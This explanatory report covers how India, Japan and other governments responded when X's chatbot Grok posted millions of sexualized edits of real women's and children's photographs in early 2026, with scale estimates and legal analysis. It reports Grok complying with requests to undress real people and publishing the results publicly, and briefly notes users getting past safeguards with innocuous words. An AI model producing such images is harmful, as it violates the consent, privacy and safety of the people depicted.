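# How India, Japan, Brazil and other governments responded to Grok's sexualized images in January 2026

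## What Grok produced and when governments reacted

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of real women and children into sexualized images, which appeared publicly on the site. In response, India sent X a notice with a deadline, Japan asked the company to make improvements, Brazilian authorities issued a non-binding recommendation that prepared the way for penalties, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

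Elon Musk controls both X and xAI, which developed Grok. The two became subsidiaries of one holding company in March 2025, and on 2 February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, became the parent of that holding company. Some lawsuits from later in 2026 therefore name SpaceX.

The disputed pictures are nonconsensual sexualized images, which show a real, identifiable person nude, undressed or in a sexual way without that person's agreement. AI made these from ordinary photographs. The category extends beyond nudity to images such as a portrait altered to show the woman in a transparent bikini.

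### How the feature worked

Grok has its own account on X, @Grok. Users could have someone's photograph altered without that person's consent by replying to it, tagging @Grok and describing the change, such as "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture as a reply in the same thread, where the woman in the photograph, her followers and anyone else could see it.

After an investigation under Canada's private-sector privacy law, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada described three routes to Grok's image tools in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Users could ask the @Grok account on X, open a Grok chat inside X, or go to the separate Grok app and website. Pictures requested from @Grok in a public thread were public by default. Other people saw pictures made through the chat, app or website only if the user shared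 them. xAI let the @Grok account generate images in March 2025 and edit them about a month later. In July 2025 it introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which kept the face in an edited picture closer to the original.

On 23 and 24 December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), the button was on by default, users could not opt out, and they were not told when someone edited their pictures. Early coverage, such as Fatimah's *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (2026), connected the wave of complaints with this button, but the button probably explains only part of it. The Canadian findings describe the button as a link to Grok's own website, where the user could download the result or post it on X. The automatic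 public replies came from @Grok, which had been able to edit photographs for about eight months.

The number of people using Grok rose at the end of December. On 31 December, Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days before that, Grok had posted 311,762 images on X. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many. These counts come from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article based on data from Tweet Binder, which collects posts on X.

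X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Some no doubt did, but many requests were much blunter. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that "her", "put", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were prominent in users' image requests.

Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them under someone else's post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. In most of the cases involving minors that Bouchaud examined, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request (one wanted to appear as a ballerina). Other users then asked for sexual versions in the comments, and Grok produced them.

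"Undressing" apps had existed for years. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that most add little to a freely available image model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that the user uploads one photograph of a clothed person and gets back an unclothed version. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides this older process into four steps: the user had to find a tool, obtain and upload a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and then distribute it elsewhere. Each step took effort, and the user could stop after making the image and before publishing it.

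X combined the four steps into one. The tool and the photograph were already on the platform, and generating an image also published it, often where the target's own contacts could see it. Users did this from accounts that showed their usernames, which surprised Pfefferkorn. The tool's maker and the publisher of its output also had the same owner, which had not usually been the case with undressing apps.

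### Estimates of scale

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show minors. Officials and newspapers quote this estimate more often than any other.

CCDH estimated the figure of 3 million from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly in the period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample (65 percent) were sexualized, and 101 of them (0.5 percent of the sample) probably showed children. Scaled up to all the images, those shares give estimates of 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

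The totals are less precise than they look. The larger one comes from a random sample of 20,000 images, with a margin of error of about 30,000 either way, which hardly matters for a total that size. The estimate for children rests on 101 images, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's estimate depends more on how it sorted the images than on chance. It counted a photorealistic image as sexualized if it showed a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. A fairly ordinary beach picture would meet that definition. An AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, first sorted the images. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the model reached an F1 score of 95 percent and that people checked every image of a child by hand.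 An F1 score falls when a classifier flags the wrong images or misses the right ones.

CCDH's estimate also does not account for consent. The group did not examine the original photographs or the users' prompts. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH therefore could not tell whether an image was an edited photograph or an invented scene, whether the original was already sexualized, or whether the person had agreed. The 3 million figure is not a count of nonconsensual sexualized images, although others have used it that way. The Canadian commissioner's findings, for example, refer to 3 million "sexualized deepfakes", a word that implies a manipulated likeness.

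Later evidence suggests that consent was rare when users asked Grok for sexualized pictures of real people. In a sample from February and March 2026, Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user made such a request and Grok complied. The user wrote as the person in the picture in only 57 of them. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that wording is a weak proxy for consent. Because of how they selected the conversations, their data also cannot establish how many of CCDH's images showed people who do not exist.

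The New York Times estimated a lower number, at least 1.8 million, because it counted only sexualized images of women, over nine days. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January. One model identified images containing women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the images were sexualized images of women, and applied that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January.

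The two estimates are closer than their headline totals. CCDH's total includes men and children and covers two more days. Its figure for women, according to The Independent, was almost 2 million. In Bouchaud's sample of 20,000 images from an earlier week, 25 December to 1 January, 53 percent contained people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. That comes to about 43 percent of all images, compared with 41 percent in the Times's estimate. Three groups using different samples and classifiers thus found that around two in five pictures Grok posted were sexualized or scantily dressed images of women.

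The number of children is much less certain. Bouchaud found that 2 percent of the images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but most of those images were not sexualized. A manual search of that group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of this kind, compared with CCDH's figure of 23,000. The two figures cover different periods and use different criteria, so neither disproves the other, and the evidence supports little more precision than "thousands." Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November 2026. *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA* (2026), a New York Times report on the lawsuits published in Portuguese by C-Level Folha, repeated the figure of 1.8 million for women but gave only a minimum of 65 for children.

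X and xAI have provided little data to compare with these estimates. X told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a comparable figure for the separate app and website. CCDH, the Times and Bouchaud studied only what Grok posted publicly on X, so their estimates exclude whatever users made in private.

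For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual imagery of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work to make than images, but the difference in volume is still enormous.

### Legal terms

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, and many legal systems include AI-made images in it. In the United States, Pfefferkorn pointed out, it has been a federal crime for about 30 years to use a computer to turn a picture of a real, identifiable child into such material. CCDH's definition of a sexualized image is looser than most criminal laws, so a picture of a child that CCDH counts as sexualized may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Australia's online safety regulator had reviewed some early complaints about Grok as possible child exploitation and found none that met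 the legal threshold, according to Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*.

Legal immunity, or safe harbour, protects a platform from liability for what its users post as long as it meets set conditions. A common condition is that the platform removes illegal material once it learns of it. Even the strong American version, Section 230, does not cover violations of federal criminal law. Where immunity depends on conditions, a government can threaten to withdraw it, as India did. The rule is also based on the assumption that a user posted the material. With Grok, a user typed the request, but the picture came from an account that xAI operates.

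### Government acts from 2 January to 11 February 2026

CCDH and the New York Times both published on 22 January. By then, most of the governments that took a position had done so, based on news reports, complaints and what officials could see on X. Hendrix and Jahangir tracked official reactions up to 16 January. They list India's notice under 3 January, but the notice is dated 2 January.

- **2 January:** French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors, and the Paris prosecutor's office confirmed that it would investigate.
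- **2 January:** India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent X a notice.
- **5 January:** Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded an explanation from X.
- **5 January:** Erika Hilton, a Brazilian federal deputy, reported X and Grok to the authorities and called for a suspension.
- **8 January:** The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026.
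- **9 January:** Japan's Cabinet Office made its request to X's Japanese subsidiary.
- **10 January:** Indonesia blocked access to Grok.
- **11 January:** Malaysia restricted access to Grok.
- **12 January:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X.
- **13 January:** Malaysia announced legal action against X and xAI.
- **14 January:** California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI.
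- **15 January:** Canada's privacy commissioner extended an investigation of X to include xAI.
- **16 January:** The Philippines blocked Grok.
- **20 January:** Brazil's National Data Protection Agency (ANPD), federal prosecutors and consumer protection secretariat issued a joint recommendation to X.
- **21 January:** The Philippines lifted its block.
- **23 January:** Malaysia restored access.
- **26 January:** The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok.
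- **1 February:** Indonesia restored access.
- **3 February:** French investigators searched X's offices in Paris.
- **3 February:** Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened formal investigations into X and xAI.
- **11 February:** Brazilian authorities followed their recommendation with an order to X.

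## India's notice and the threat to X's legal immunity

MeitY, India's IT ministry, was already pressing social media companies about obscene content when the complaints about Grok began. On 29 December 2025 it sent them an advisory warning them not to host obscene, pornographic or otherwise unlawful material and telling them to review how they complied with the law. On 31 December officials met X executives in New Delhi. According to the news site Storyboard18, the executives showed how Grok's image-editing prompts worked but did not satisfy the officials, and then passed the matter to X's global compliance division.

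Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition member of parliament who sat on its information technology committee, wrote to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the next day. India Today NE's *MP Priyanka Chaturvedi flags misuse of AI tool ‘Grok’* dates her letter to 1 January. She wrote that men used fake accounts to post women's photographs and then prompted Grok to "minimise their clothing and sexualise them". She said others targeted women who had posted their own pictures. She called this a breach of women's privacy and "not just unethical but also criminal". India TV (2026) reported that she urged Vaishnaw to make X build safeguards into its AI apps.

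MeitY sent its notice on 2 January. The notice's description of the abuse closely follows Chaturvedi's, including the references to fake accounts and to women who post their own pictures, and the ministry acknowledged complaints from "parliamentary stakeholders". Officials had met X the day before Chaturvedi wrote, so her complaint did not start the matter, but it probably influenced the notice's wording and perhaps its timing.

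### What MeitY ordered

Ajit Kumar, the ministry's joint secretary for cyber laws, signed the letter and addressed it to X's chief compliance officer in India. Indian rules require large platforms to appoint such an officer, who is personally answerable for the company's compliance. LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) lists the ministry's directions.

X had to remove or disable access to all unlawful content that Grok had produced, "without delay" and without destroying evidence. India's Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules) set the time limits. For sexual images of a person, the limit was then 24 hours after a complaint from that person or someone acting for them.

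MeitY also told X to review Grok's technical design, procedures and governance, including how it processed prompts, generated output and handled images, and what guardrails it had. The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* quotes the aim as ensuring that Grok did not generate, promote or facilitate content containing nudity, sexualization or anything sexually explicit or unlawful. Read literally, this goes well beyond nonconsensual images, because X would also have had to stop Grok from generating nude images of fictional people.

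Against users, X had to enforce its own terms of service, with suspension or termination of the accounts that broke them.

Finally, X had 72 hours to send the ministry an "Action Taken Report". The report had to describe the technical and organizational measures X had adopted or proposed for Grok, the compliance officer's role, the action X had taken against content and accounts, and how X would meet its duty to report crimes. The Wire (2026) put the deadline at Monday, 5 January. After that, X had to keep complying in a way that it could demonstrate and others could audit.

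MeitY sent all this only to X, not to xAI, and described Grok as a service "developed by you". It relied on the duties that Indian law places on social media platforms and held X responsible for the AI tool as well. Avanti Deshpande and Jhanvi Anam, lawyers at the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, criticized this approach in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle* (2026). They argued that it regulated Grok only indirectly, through X, and that a similar chatbot outside any social network might escape these duties altogether. The separate Grok app and website raise the same difficulty.

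### The laws MeitY cited

X's duties as a platform came from the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and the IT Rules. MeitY also warned that obscene or sexual content, including content made with AI, could lead to prosecution under several laws:

- **Sections 66E, 67, 67A and 67B of the IT Act**, which deal with violations of privacy, obscene material, sexually explicit material and sexual material involving children. Section 85 extends offences under the Act to companies.
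- **The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita of 2023**, India's general criminal code.
- **The Indecent Representation of Women (Prohibition) Act of 1986.**
- **The Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act of 2012.**
- **The Young Persons (Harmful Publications) Act of 1956.**

The notice also cited Section 33 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita of 2023, India's code of criminal procedure, which makes it compulsory to report certain offences, including organized cybercrime. A company that knows of such an offence and does not report it may commit a separate offence.

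Much of this law is about decency. Deshpande and Anam object that the wrong is the lack of consent, whether or not anyone judges the picture obscene. This matters in Grok's case because so many of the requests were for bikinis, and a court might well decide that a picture of a woman in a bikini is not obscene, however strongly she objects to it. MeitY partly addressed consent by including anything that invades "bodily privacy" in its list of punishable content, but most of its letter concerns content that is "obscene", "vulgar" or "indecent".

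### Why "investigation" is the wrong word

MeitY had largely made up its mind before X replied. It told the company that the abuse reflected "a serious failure of platform-level safeguards and enforcement mechanisms" and ordered remedies. News coverage often described governments as "investigating" Grok, but the word does not fit what India did, because an investigator collects evidence before deciding whether someone has broken the law.

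The ministry did ask X for information, under Rule 4(9) of the IT Rules. The letter, whose full text appears in *'Grave violation of dignity'*, describes the rule as a duty to supply clarifications and action reports on request. But the ministry mainly wanted to know how X was carrying out its orders. Almost three weeks later, Deshpande and Anam noted that the ministry had opened no dedicated investigative process for Grok. In Britain, by contrast, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had broken the law.

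"Notice" is a better term than "order" for the document MeitY sent to X. India's state broadcaster used it the same evening in News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). A notice is a formal letter in which an authority cites legal duties, demands action by a deadline and names the consequences of refusal. The Hitavada's *Govt directs X to remove vulgar, unlawful content* uses both terms, and "order" is defensible because MeitY wrote that X "is hereby directed" to act.

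It is less clear whether MeitY had the power to order all of it. The ministry invoked its powers under the IT Act and the IT Rules in general terms but named no provision that lets it order a review of a product's design. The Internet Freedom Foundation maintains that neither the Act nor the Rules let the ministry issue general compliance directions, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images*. The demand for a report has the firmest basis because Rule 4(9) covers it.

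MeitY had a stronger tool that it did not use against Grok. Section 69A of the IT Act permits the government to issue blocking orders on specified grounds, as Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) explains. The ministry's threat rested instead on Section 79 and the prospect of prosecution.

### What Section 79 protects

Section 79 of the IT Act, India's safe harbour rule, protects "intermediaries". The Act's definition covers anyone who "on behalf of another person receives, stores or transmits" an electronic record (quoted in Amnesty International, 2026). The category ranges from telephone companies and search engines to cyber cafes.

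To keep its immunity, an intermediary must not initiate the content, modify it or select who receives it. It must also observe "due diligence", which means the duties in the IT Rules: appointing a compliance officer, handling complaints, making reasonable efforts to keep unlawful material off the service. And it must remove unlawful material within the time limits once a court order or a reasoned government notice has told it that the material is there. (Whether a picture that Grok itself makes counts as someone else's content at all is a further dispute.)

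In a hypothetical case, a man in Pune uses Grok to turn a colleague's photograph into a sexually explicit picture. The picture appears on X, and she complains to the company. If X removes it within 24 hours and has met its other duties, it can plead Section 79 in any later case, and only the man is liable.

Suppose instead that X ignores her for a week. A prosecutor could then argue that X has forfeited its immunity and charge the company under Section 67A with publishing sexually explicit material. Section 85 could allow the prosecutor to charge the people who run the company too. The woman might also sue X. The prosecutor would still have to prove the offence, but X could no longer defeat the charge simply by showing that someone else made the post. X would face the same argument over every unlawful post it had failed to remove, which makes the threat serious for a platform with so many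 posts.

MeitY told X that failure to observe due diligence "shall result in the loss of the exemption from liability", as though the loss would be automatic. But a few days later, when asked whether X still had its immunity, government officials told the news agency PTI that the question comes up when somebody files a case in court, according to ThePrint's *Reply not adequate* (2026). An intermediary then loses its immunity if it failed to act after notification or neglected its due diligence.

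According to that account, courts decide case by case whether X has immunity, and the ministry cannot cancel it as it might cancel a licence. But MeitY can make immunity harder for X to claim. After the ministry's notice of 2 January, X could hardly tell a judge that it had not known about the problem.

Indian courts have already narrowed the protection. In 2016 and 2018 the Delhi High Court held that intermediaries may forfeit immunity if they take an active part in what passes through their services, rather than passively carrying it. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to the government's system for demanding removals, which includes Sahyog, a portal set up under the Home Ministry. The court held that a platform that fails to comply with Section 79's removal requirements can lose its protection. X appealed, so it was already in court with the government over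 Section 79 when the Grok notice arrived.

### X's replies

X first responded in public, posting from its Safety account on Sunday, 4 January, that it removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible. The post added that anyone who prompted Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users and did not address why Grok had complied with their requests.

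The company also asked MeitY for two more days (Sinha, 2026, *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*). The ministry agreed (Outlook Business, *Govt Extends Deadline for X to Submit Report on Grok AI*), and the new deadline was 5 p.m. on 7 January.

X replied that day but did not say publicly what it had submitted. Almost everything known about the reply comes from unnamed officials. They told PTI that it was long and detailed, and that in it X said it respected Indian law, called India a big market, and explained its removal policies, including those for nonconsensual sexualized images. A senior official told The Hindu (2026) that X insisted it was "in compliance" with Indian law.

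The officials were not satisfied with X's reply, which one of PTI's sources described as neither "an eyewash nor defiant, but certainly not adequate". It lacked details of what X had taken down, what it had done about the Grok content specifically and how it would prevent a recurrence. MeitY therefore sent X a second notice. Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* explains that X had promised to punish users who made such pictures, while the ministry wanted to know which technical safeguards would stop Grok from making them.

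On 11 January, government sources told PTI that X had "accepted its mistake", would comply with Indian law and would not allow obscene imagery in future. They also said that about 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked and more than 600 accounts deleted (PTI report in Deccan Herald, *Grok AI obscene content*, 2026).

The admission deserves caution because its wording comes from unnamed officials, who had an interest in showing that the notice had worked, and because X had reportedly insisted four days earlier that it was complying with the law. The two positions are compatible, since a company can regret what happened on its service without conceding that it broke the law. In later commentary, Supreme Court Observer wrote that X "acknowledged its mistake", and Deshpande and Anam wrote that it "admitted to failures", but neither cited a statement by the company.

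No one has estimated how many of Grok's images showed people in India or broke Indian law, so it is also hard to tell how much of the problem the 3,500 items represent. The officials did not say whether X had blocked the items everywhere or only for users in India. Deshpande and Anam point out that nobody had independently verified how many victims there were or whether X's fixes were adequate.

Progress on MeitY's demands was uneven. The officials could give numbers for removed content and deleted accounts, but they reported only a promise about Grok's design, which was the subject of the second notice.

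Sinha found the tone restrained for MeitY, which had sent law enforcement officers to deliver notices in an earlier dispute, and linked the restraint to the political risk of confronting American technology companies.

### The February rules on AI-made content

India tightened its law on 10 February 2026, when MeitY notified (officially published as law) new rules on AI-made content. The rules took effect on 20 February, as Bar and Bench (2026) reported at the time. GALA's *India's 2026 IT Rules Amendment* gives their official gazette number, G.S.R. 120(E). Sinha wrote in January that the government had notified the rules in November 2025, but this was wrong. Deshpande and Anam, writing a week after Sinha, described them as a draft still under consideration. Some details in Sinha's account, such as a label covering at least 10 percent of the image, therefore describe the draft.

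The draft rules predate the Grok scandal, but the rules cover much of what Grok had done. They amend the IT Rules to extend platforms' existing duties to "synthetically generated information", which means realistic audio or pictures created or altered with AI. Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026) notes exceptions for routine editing and for changes that improve accessibility.

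The time limits for removing content became much shorter. Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. The limit is two hours for sexual images and impersonation, according to Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*. MeitY's January letter had cited 24 hours for complaints about sexual images. Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) reported the same limits in August.

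Platforms must also label lawful AI-made content clearly and attach metadata that makes it traceable. They must remind users at least every three months that breaking the platform's rules can lead to immediate suspension. In some cases they may have to disclose a user's identity, which has raised concerns about anonymity.

The most important change for a tool like Grok is that a platform must now use automated tools or other technical measures to stop its users from creating unlawful synthetic content, as well as from spreading it. MeitY had asked X for this in January on a weaker legal basis. A platform that neglects the new duties risks losing its Section 79 immunity, the same sanction as before.

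The rules bind intermediaries, and the government has avoided saying whether an AI chatbot is one. When a member of the lower house asked in July, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied in writing that it "depends upon the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs, ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reported. The member also asked whether the government would issue guidelines separating services that pass on other people's content from those that generate their own, but Prasada announced none.

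### Whether X lost its immunity

X did not lose its legal immunity. Supreme Court Observer wrote in early 2026 that X retained its protection under Section 79, and in November Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* still counted X among the platforms that had it. No Indian court is reported to have found that X forfeited immunity over Grok, and the notice does not appear to have led to a prosecution of the company.

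Indian politicians and officials continued to make the same threat to other companies, over matters of very different seriousness. In early August a parliamentary committee warned Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that it could lose immunity unless Mark Zuckerberg apologized for Facebook's brief removal of a video by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Two weeks later the government told Meta that the protection does not cover child sexual abuse material, according to Hindustan Times' *No safe harbour in case of child sexual abuse content* (2026).

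India's Supreme Court identified this weakness in an order of 15 October 2026, in a case about child sexual abuse material. Yadav reports in *Children too have fundamental right to access internet* that the court ordered a national database to help detect such material. The judges considered loss of immunity too drastic a penalty for routine failures and too weak a deterrent against persistent ones. They called for proportionate penalties, including fines, with loss of immunity as a last resort. MeitY had no such fine to impose when it found X's reply inadequate, and it wrote the company another letter.

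By early November the ministry was discussing a much broader change, under which services that only carry messages would keep their immunity, while platforms that use algorithms to rank, promote or suppress posts would lose it. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) reported that officials were also considering a system for faster removal of deepfakes and nonconsensual images. The talks were at an early stage, and any change would need Parliament's approval. The motives Free Press Journal describes are mostly unrelated to the Grok affair: the dispute with Meta, Instagram's role in student protests in July, and a suspicion within the establishment that algorithms favour the opposition. But one idea under discussion, requiring platforms to give the government advance notice of major product changes, would have applied to X's "Edit Image"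 button in December 2025.

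## Japan's request to X

Japan's Cabinet Office, which oversees the country's AI law, made its request to X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January. Kimi Onoda, the minister for economic security and AI strategy, made the request public on 16 January at a press conference after a cabinet meeting.

The Cabinet Office had called on X to act against the use of Grok to sexualize pictures of real people and to report how it planned to deal with the problem, according to Bernama's *Japan Calls on X to Take Measures Against AI-Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), which carried a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Onoda said X had not replied. Kaneko's *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that the government would examine "all possible options, including legal measures", if the situation did not improve. Kwaak's *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake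 images, promises action* (2026) called this Japan's "sternest warning yet".

Kaneko also described Japan as the latest country to "probe" X, but Japan, like India in its notice, mainly wanted to make X change what Grok could do.

Onoda spoke two days after xAI announced limits on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Japan had made its request before those limits, so X could have presented them as its answer, but Onoda said the company had still not responded. According to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026), the government was seeking clearer answers on how X would prevent such images, and the Cabinet Office was examining whether the existing measures worked.

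X's public position did not settle either point. As in India, the company stressed removing content, here "high-priority violative content" including CSAM and nonconsensual nudity. Images of women in bikinis do not fall under nudity.

### What X risked by ignoring the request

Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to act, with no penalty for refusing and nothing comparable to India's threat of prosecution.

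Japanese officials often make such requests, which the law calls administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*). The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines the term broadly enough to include most cases in which an agency asks, but does not order, a particular company to do something. The Act also makes compliance voluntary and forbids officials to treat a company worse for declining.

Onoda's "legal measures" were therefore probably weaker than the English phrase suggests. Kyodo named one possible next step, guidance under the AI law, but X could have refused that too without being fined. The phrase might also have covered new legislation, which would have taken months at least.

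An official who makes a request does not have to prove that the company broke the law, and can ask it to stop doing something lawful. Companies often comply because they will deal with the same officials again, or because they fear bad publicity or a stricter law. X also had a large business to protect in Japan, where it reportedly has tens of millions of users. The government had taken the same approach with OpenAI in 2025, when it asked for improvements to Sora, a video generator that was producing videos closely resembling Japanese anime.

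The effect of Japan's request depends on the company caring what the ministry thinks. A company that does not care can leave the letter unanswered, as X appeared to have done as of 16 January.

### What the AI law allows

Japan's AI law took full effect on 1 September 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's page on the law, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, it aims both to encourage innovation in a country that has been slow to develop and use AI, and to respond to the risks that worry many of its people.

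Article 16, the part of the law relevant to Grok, provides for the government to gather information about how people develop and use AI, analyse cases in which AI has harmed someone's rights or interests, and give companies guidance, advice and information based on the results. It also mentions "other necessary measures", but the law imposes no duties backed by penalties on companies. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), a Japanese news report on plans to revise the law.

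On 27 May 2025, before the AI law passed, Toshiko Takeya of the Komeito party asked whether the bill contained anything to prevent AI-made child pornography and sexual images of private individuals. Minoru Kiuchi, then the responsible minister, replied that the government would rely on the Penal Code, the child pornography law and the revenge porn law. Where those laws could not easily deal with a case, it would investigate under Article 16 of the bill and offer guidance and advice. 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a guide to parliamentary debates, notes that the answer set no time limit for removing images or helping victims.

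One of the government's first two studies under the AI law was about AI tools that make sexual deepfakes. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について* summarizes the results. Officials checked about 50 web apps that reportedly could make such images and found that only a few still could. Cloud companies had suspended the others, or told their operators to disable the function, for breaking the cloud companies' terms of service. Downloadable software was harder to control. Officials counted at least 10,000 image and video generators, some of which could make sexual deepfakes, and found instructions simple enough for secondary school pupils to follow.

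A nonprofit that helps victims told the Cabinet Office that the targets had shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. It had seen more cases in March and April, presumably because people were misusing graduation albums. The images spread mostly in closed online groups, so officials thought they were probably missing much of the problem.

Grok did not match this description because it replied publicly on X. The study had included a commitment to consider countermeasures with other ministries, but in January the office could still use only Article 16 against X.

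### One altered photograph under Japan's existing laws

Suppose a woman in Osaka posts a photo of herself in office clothes. A stranger tags @Grok and asks it to put her in a bikini, and Grok posts the result under her photo. Several Japanese laws might apply, but most fit her case poorly.

Under Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code, people who distribute obscene images can be imprisoned for up to two years. The police mostly use the article against pictures far more explicit than one of someone in a bikini, especially those that show genitals without the usual pixelation.

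**The revenge porn law**, passed in 2014, punishes people who publish private sexual images without the subject's consent. It defines these as images in which someone photographed the person naked, partly naked or in a sexual act. The law probably does not help the woman in Osaka, because Grok generated the body and nobody photographed her that way. Kiuchi included the law in his list for parliament, but it is weakest against images that combine a real face with an artificial body.

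Defamation, under Article 230 of the Penal Code, requires a public statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Japanese police have used it against people who made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, since viewers might believe the celebrities had really appeared in pornography. When a stranger replies to a woman's photograph on X by asking Grok to put her in a bikini, the original photograph and the request are in the same thread, so anyone can see that the bikini is fake. Insult, under Article 231, may fit better because it does not require a statement of fact. The woman would have to file a complaint for either offence.

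Kyodo's report mentioned publicity and reputational rights. The right of publicity protects the commercial value of a famous person's likeness, so it would be little use to an office worker shown in one of these images. But Japanese courts also recognize a more general interest in not having others publish one's likeness without permission, and they award damages when the intrusion goes beyond what a person should have to tolerate. This is probably her best claim, though she would have to bring it herself in a civil court.

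The Act on the Protection of Personal Information regulates businesses, so it does not apply to individuals acting privately. It could apply to X or xAI, because a photograph that identifies someone is personal information, and the Act bars businesses from using such information in ways likely to encourage unlawful or unjust acts.

Japan's Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since April 2025, requires the largest platforms to accept removal requests from people who believe a post violates their rights. The platforms must normally tell them the decision within seven days. X may decide to leave the post up. X Corp. said in a submission to the communications ministry that it was "fully committed" to complying with the Act.

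A woman who wanted to sue a stranger over a sexualized Grok image of her would first need to know who he is. X Corp. told the ministry that it handled about 2,000 cases in 2025 in which people sought to identify users, and that in most of them the courts readily granted provisional disclosure orders. This route is workable against one user over one picture, but it would not stop Grok from making more.

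The woman can therefore ask X to remove the picture and can sue the man who requested it, but it would be hard for the police to charge him and harder still for any authority to order a change to Grok. This helps explain why the Cabinet Office made a request, which could cover bikini pictures even though no Japanese statute clearly prohibits them. The lack of a clear prohibition also makes it uncertain whether all of xAI's new limits applied in Japan, because some applied only where such images are "illegal", and xAI did not name those places.

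A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the stranger asked for a nude picture. An explicit image could be obscene, and defamation would be easier to argue if the image circulated without the original photograph.

If the photograph is of a child, Japan's child pornography law may apply. It protects everyone under 18 and covers partly naked images that expose or emphasize sexual parts of the body and are sexually arousing. Some bikini pictures might meet that definition, though many would not. The law also requires that the image depict a real child, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 in a case about computer graphics based on photographs of real girls. It is less clear whether the law covers an image that combines a real child's face with an AI-generated body.

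Child protection groups were already considering that uncertainty. *生成AI（人工知能）と子どもの人権侵害についての国民意識調査* (2026), a survey of 1,200 people by the charity ChildFund Japan, included a question on how the law should define the depiction of a real child. Interviewers began their visits on 25 January, nine days after Onoda's press conference.

### What followed in 2026

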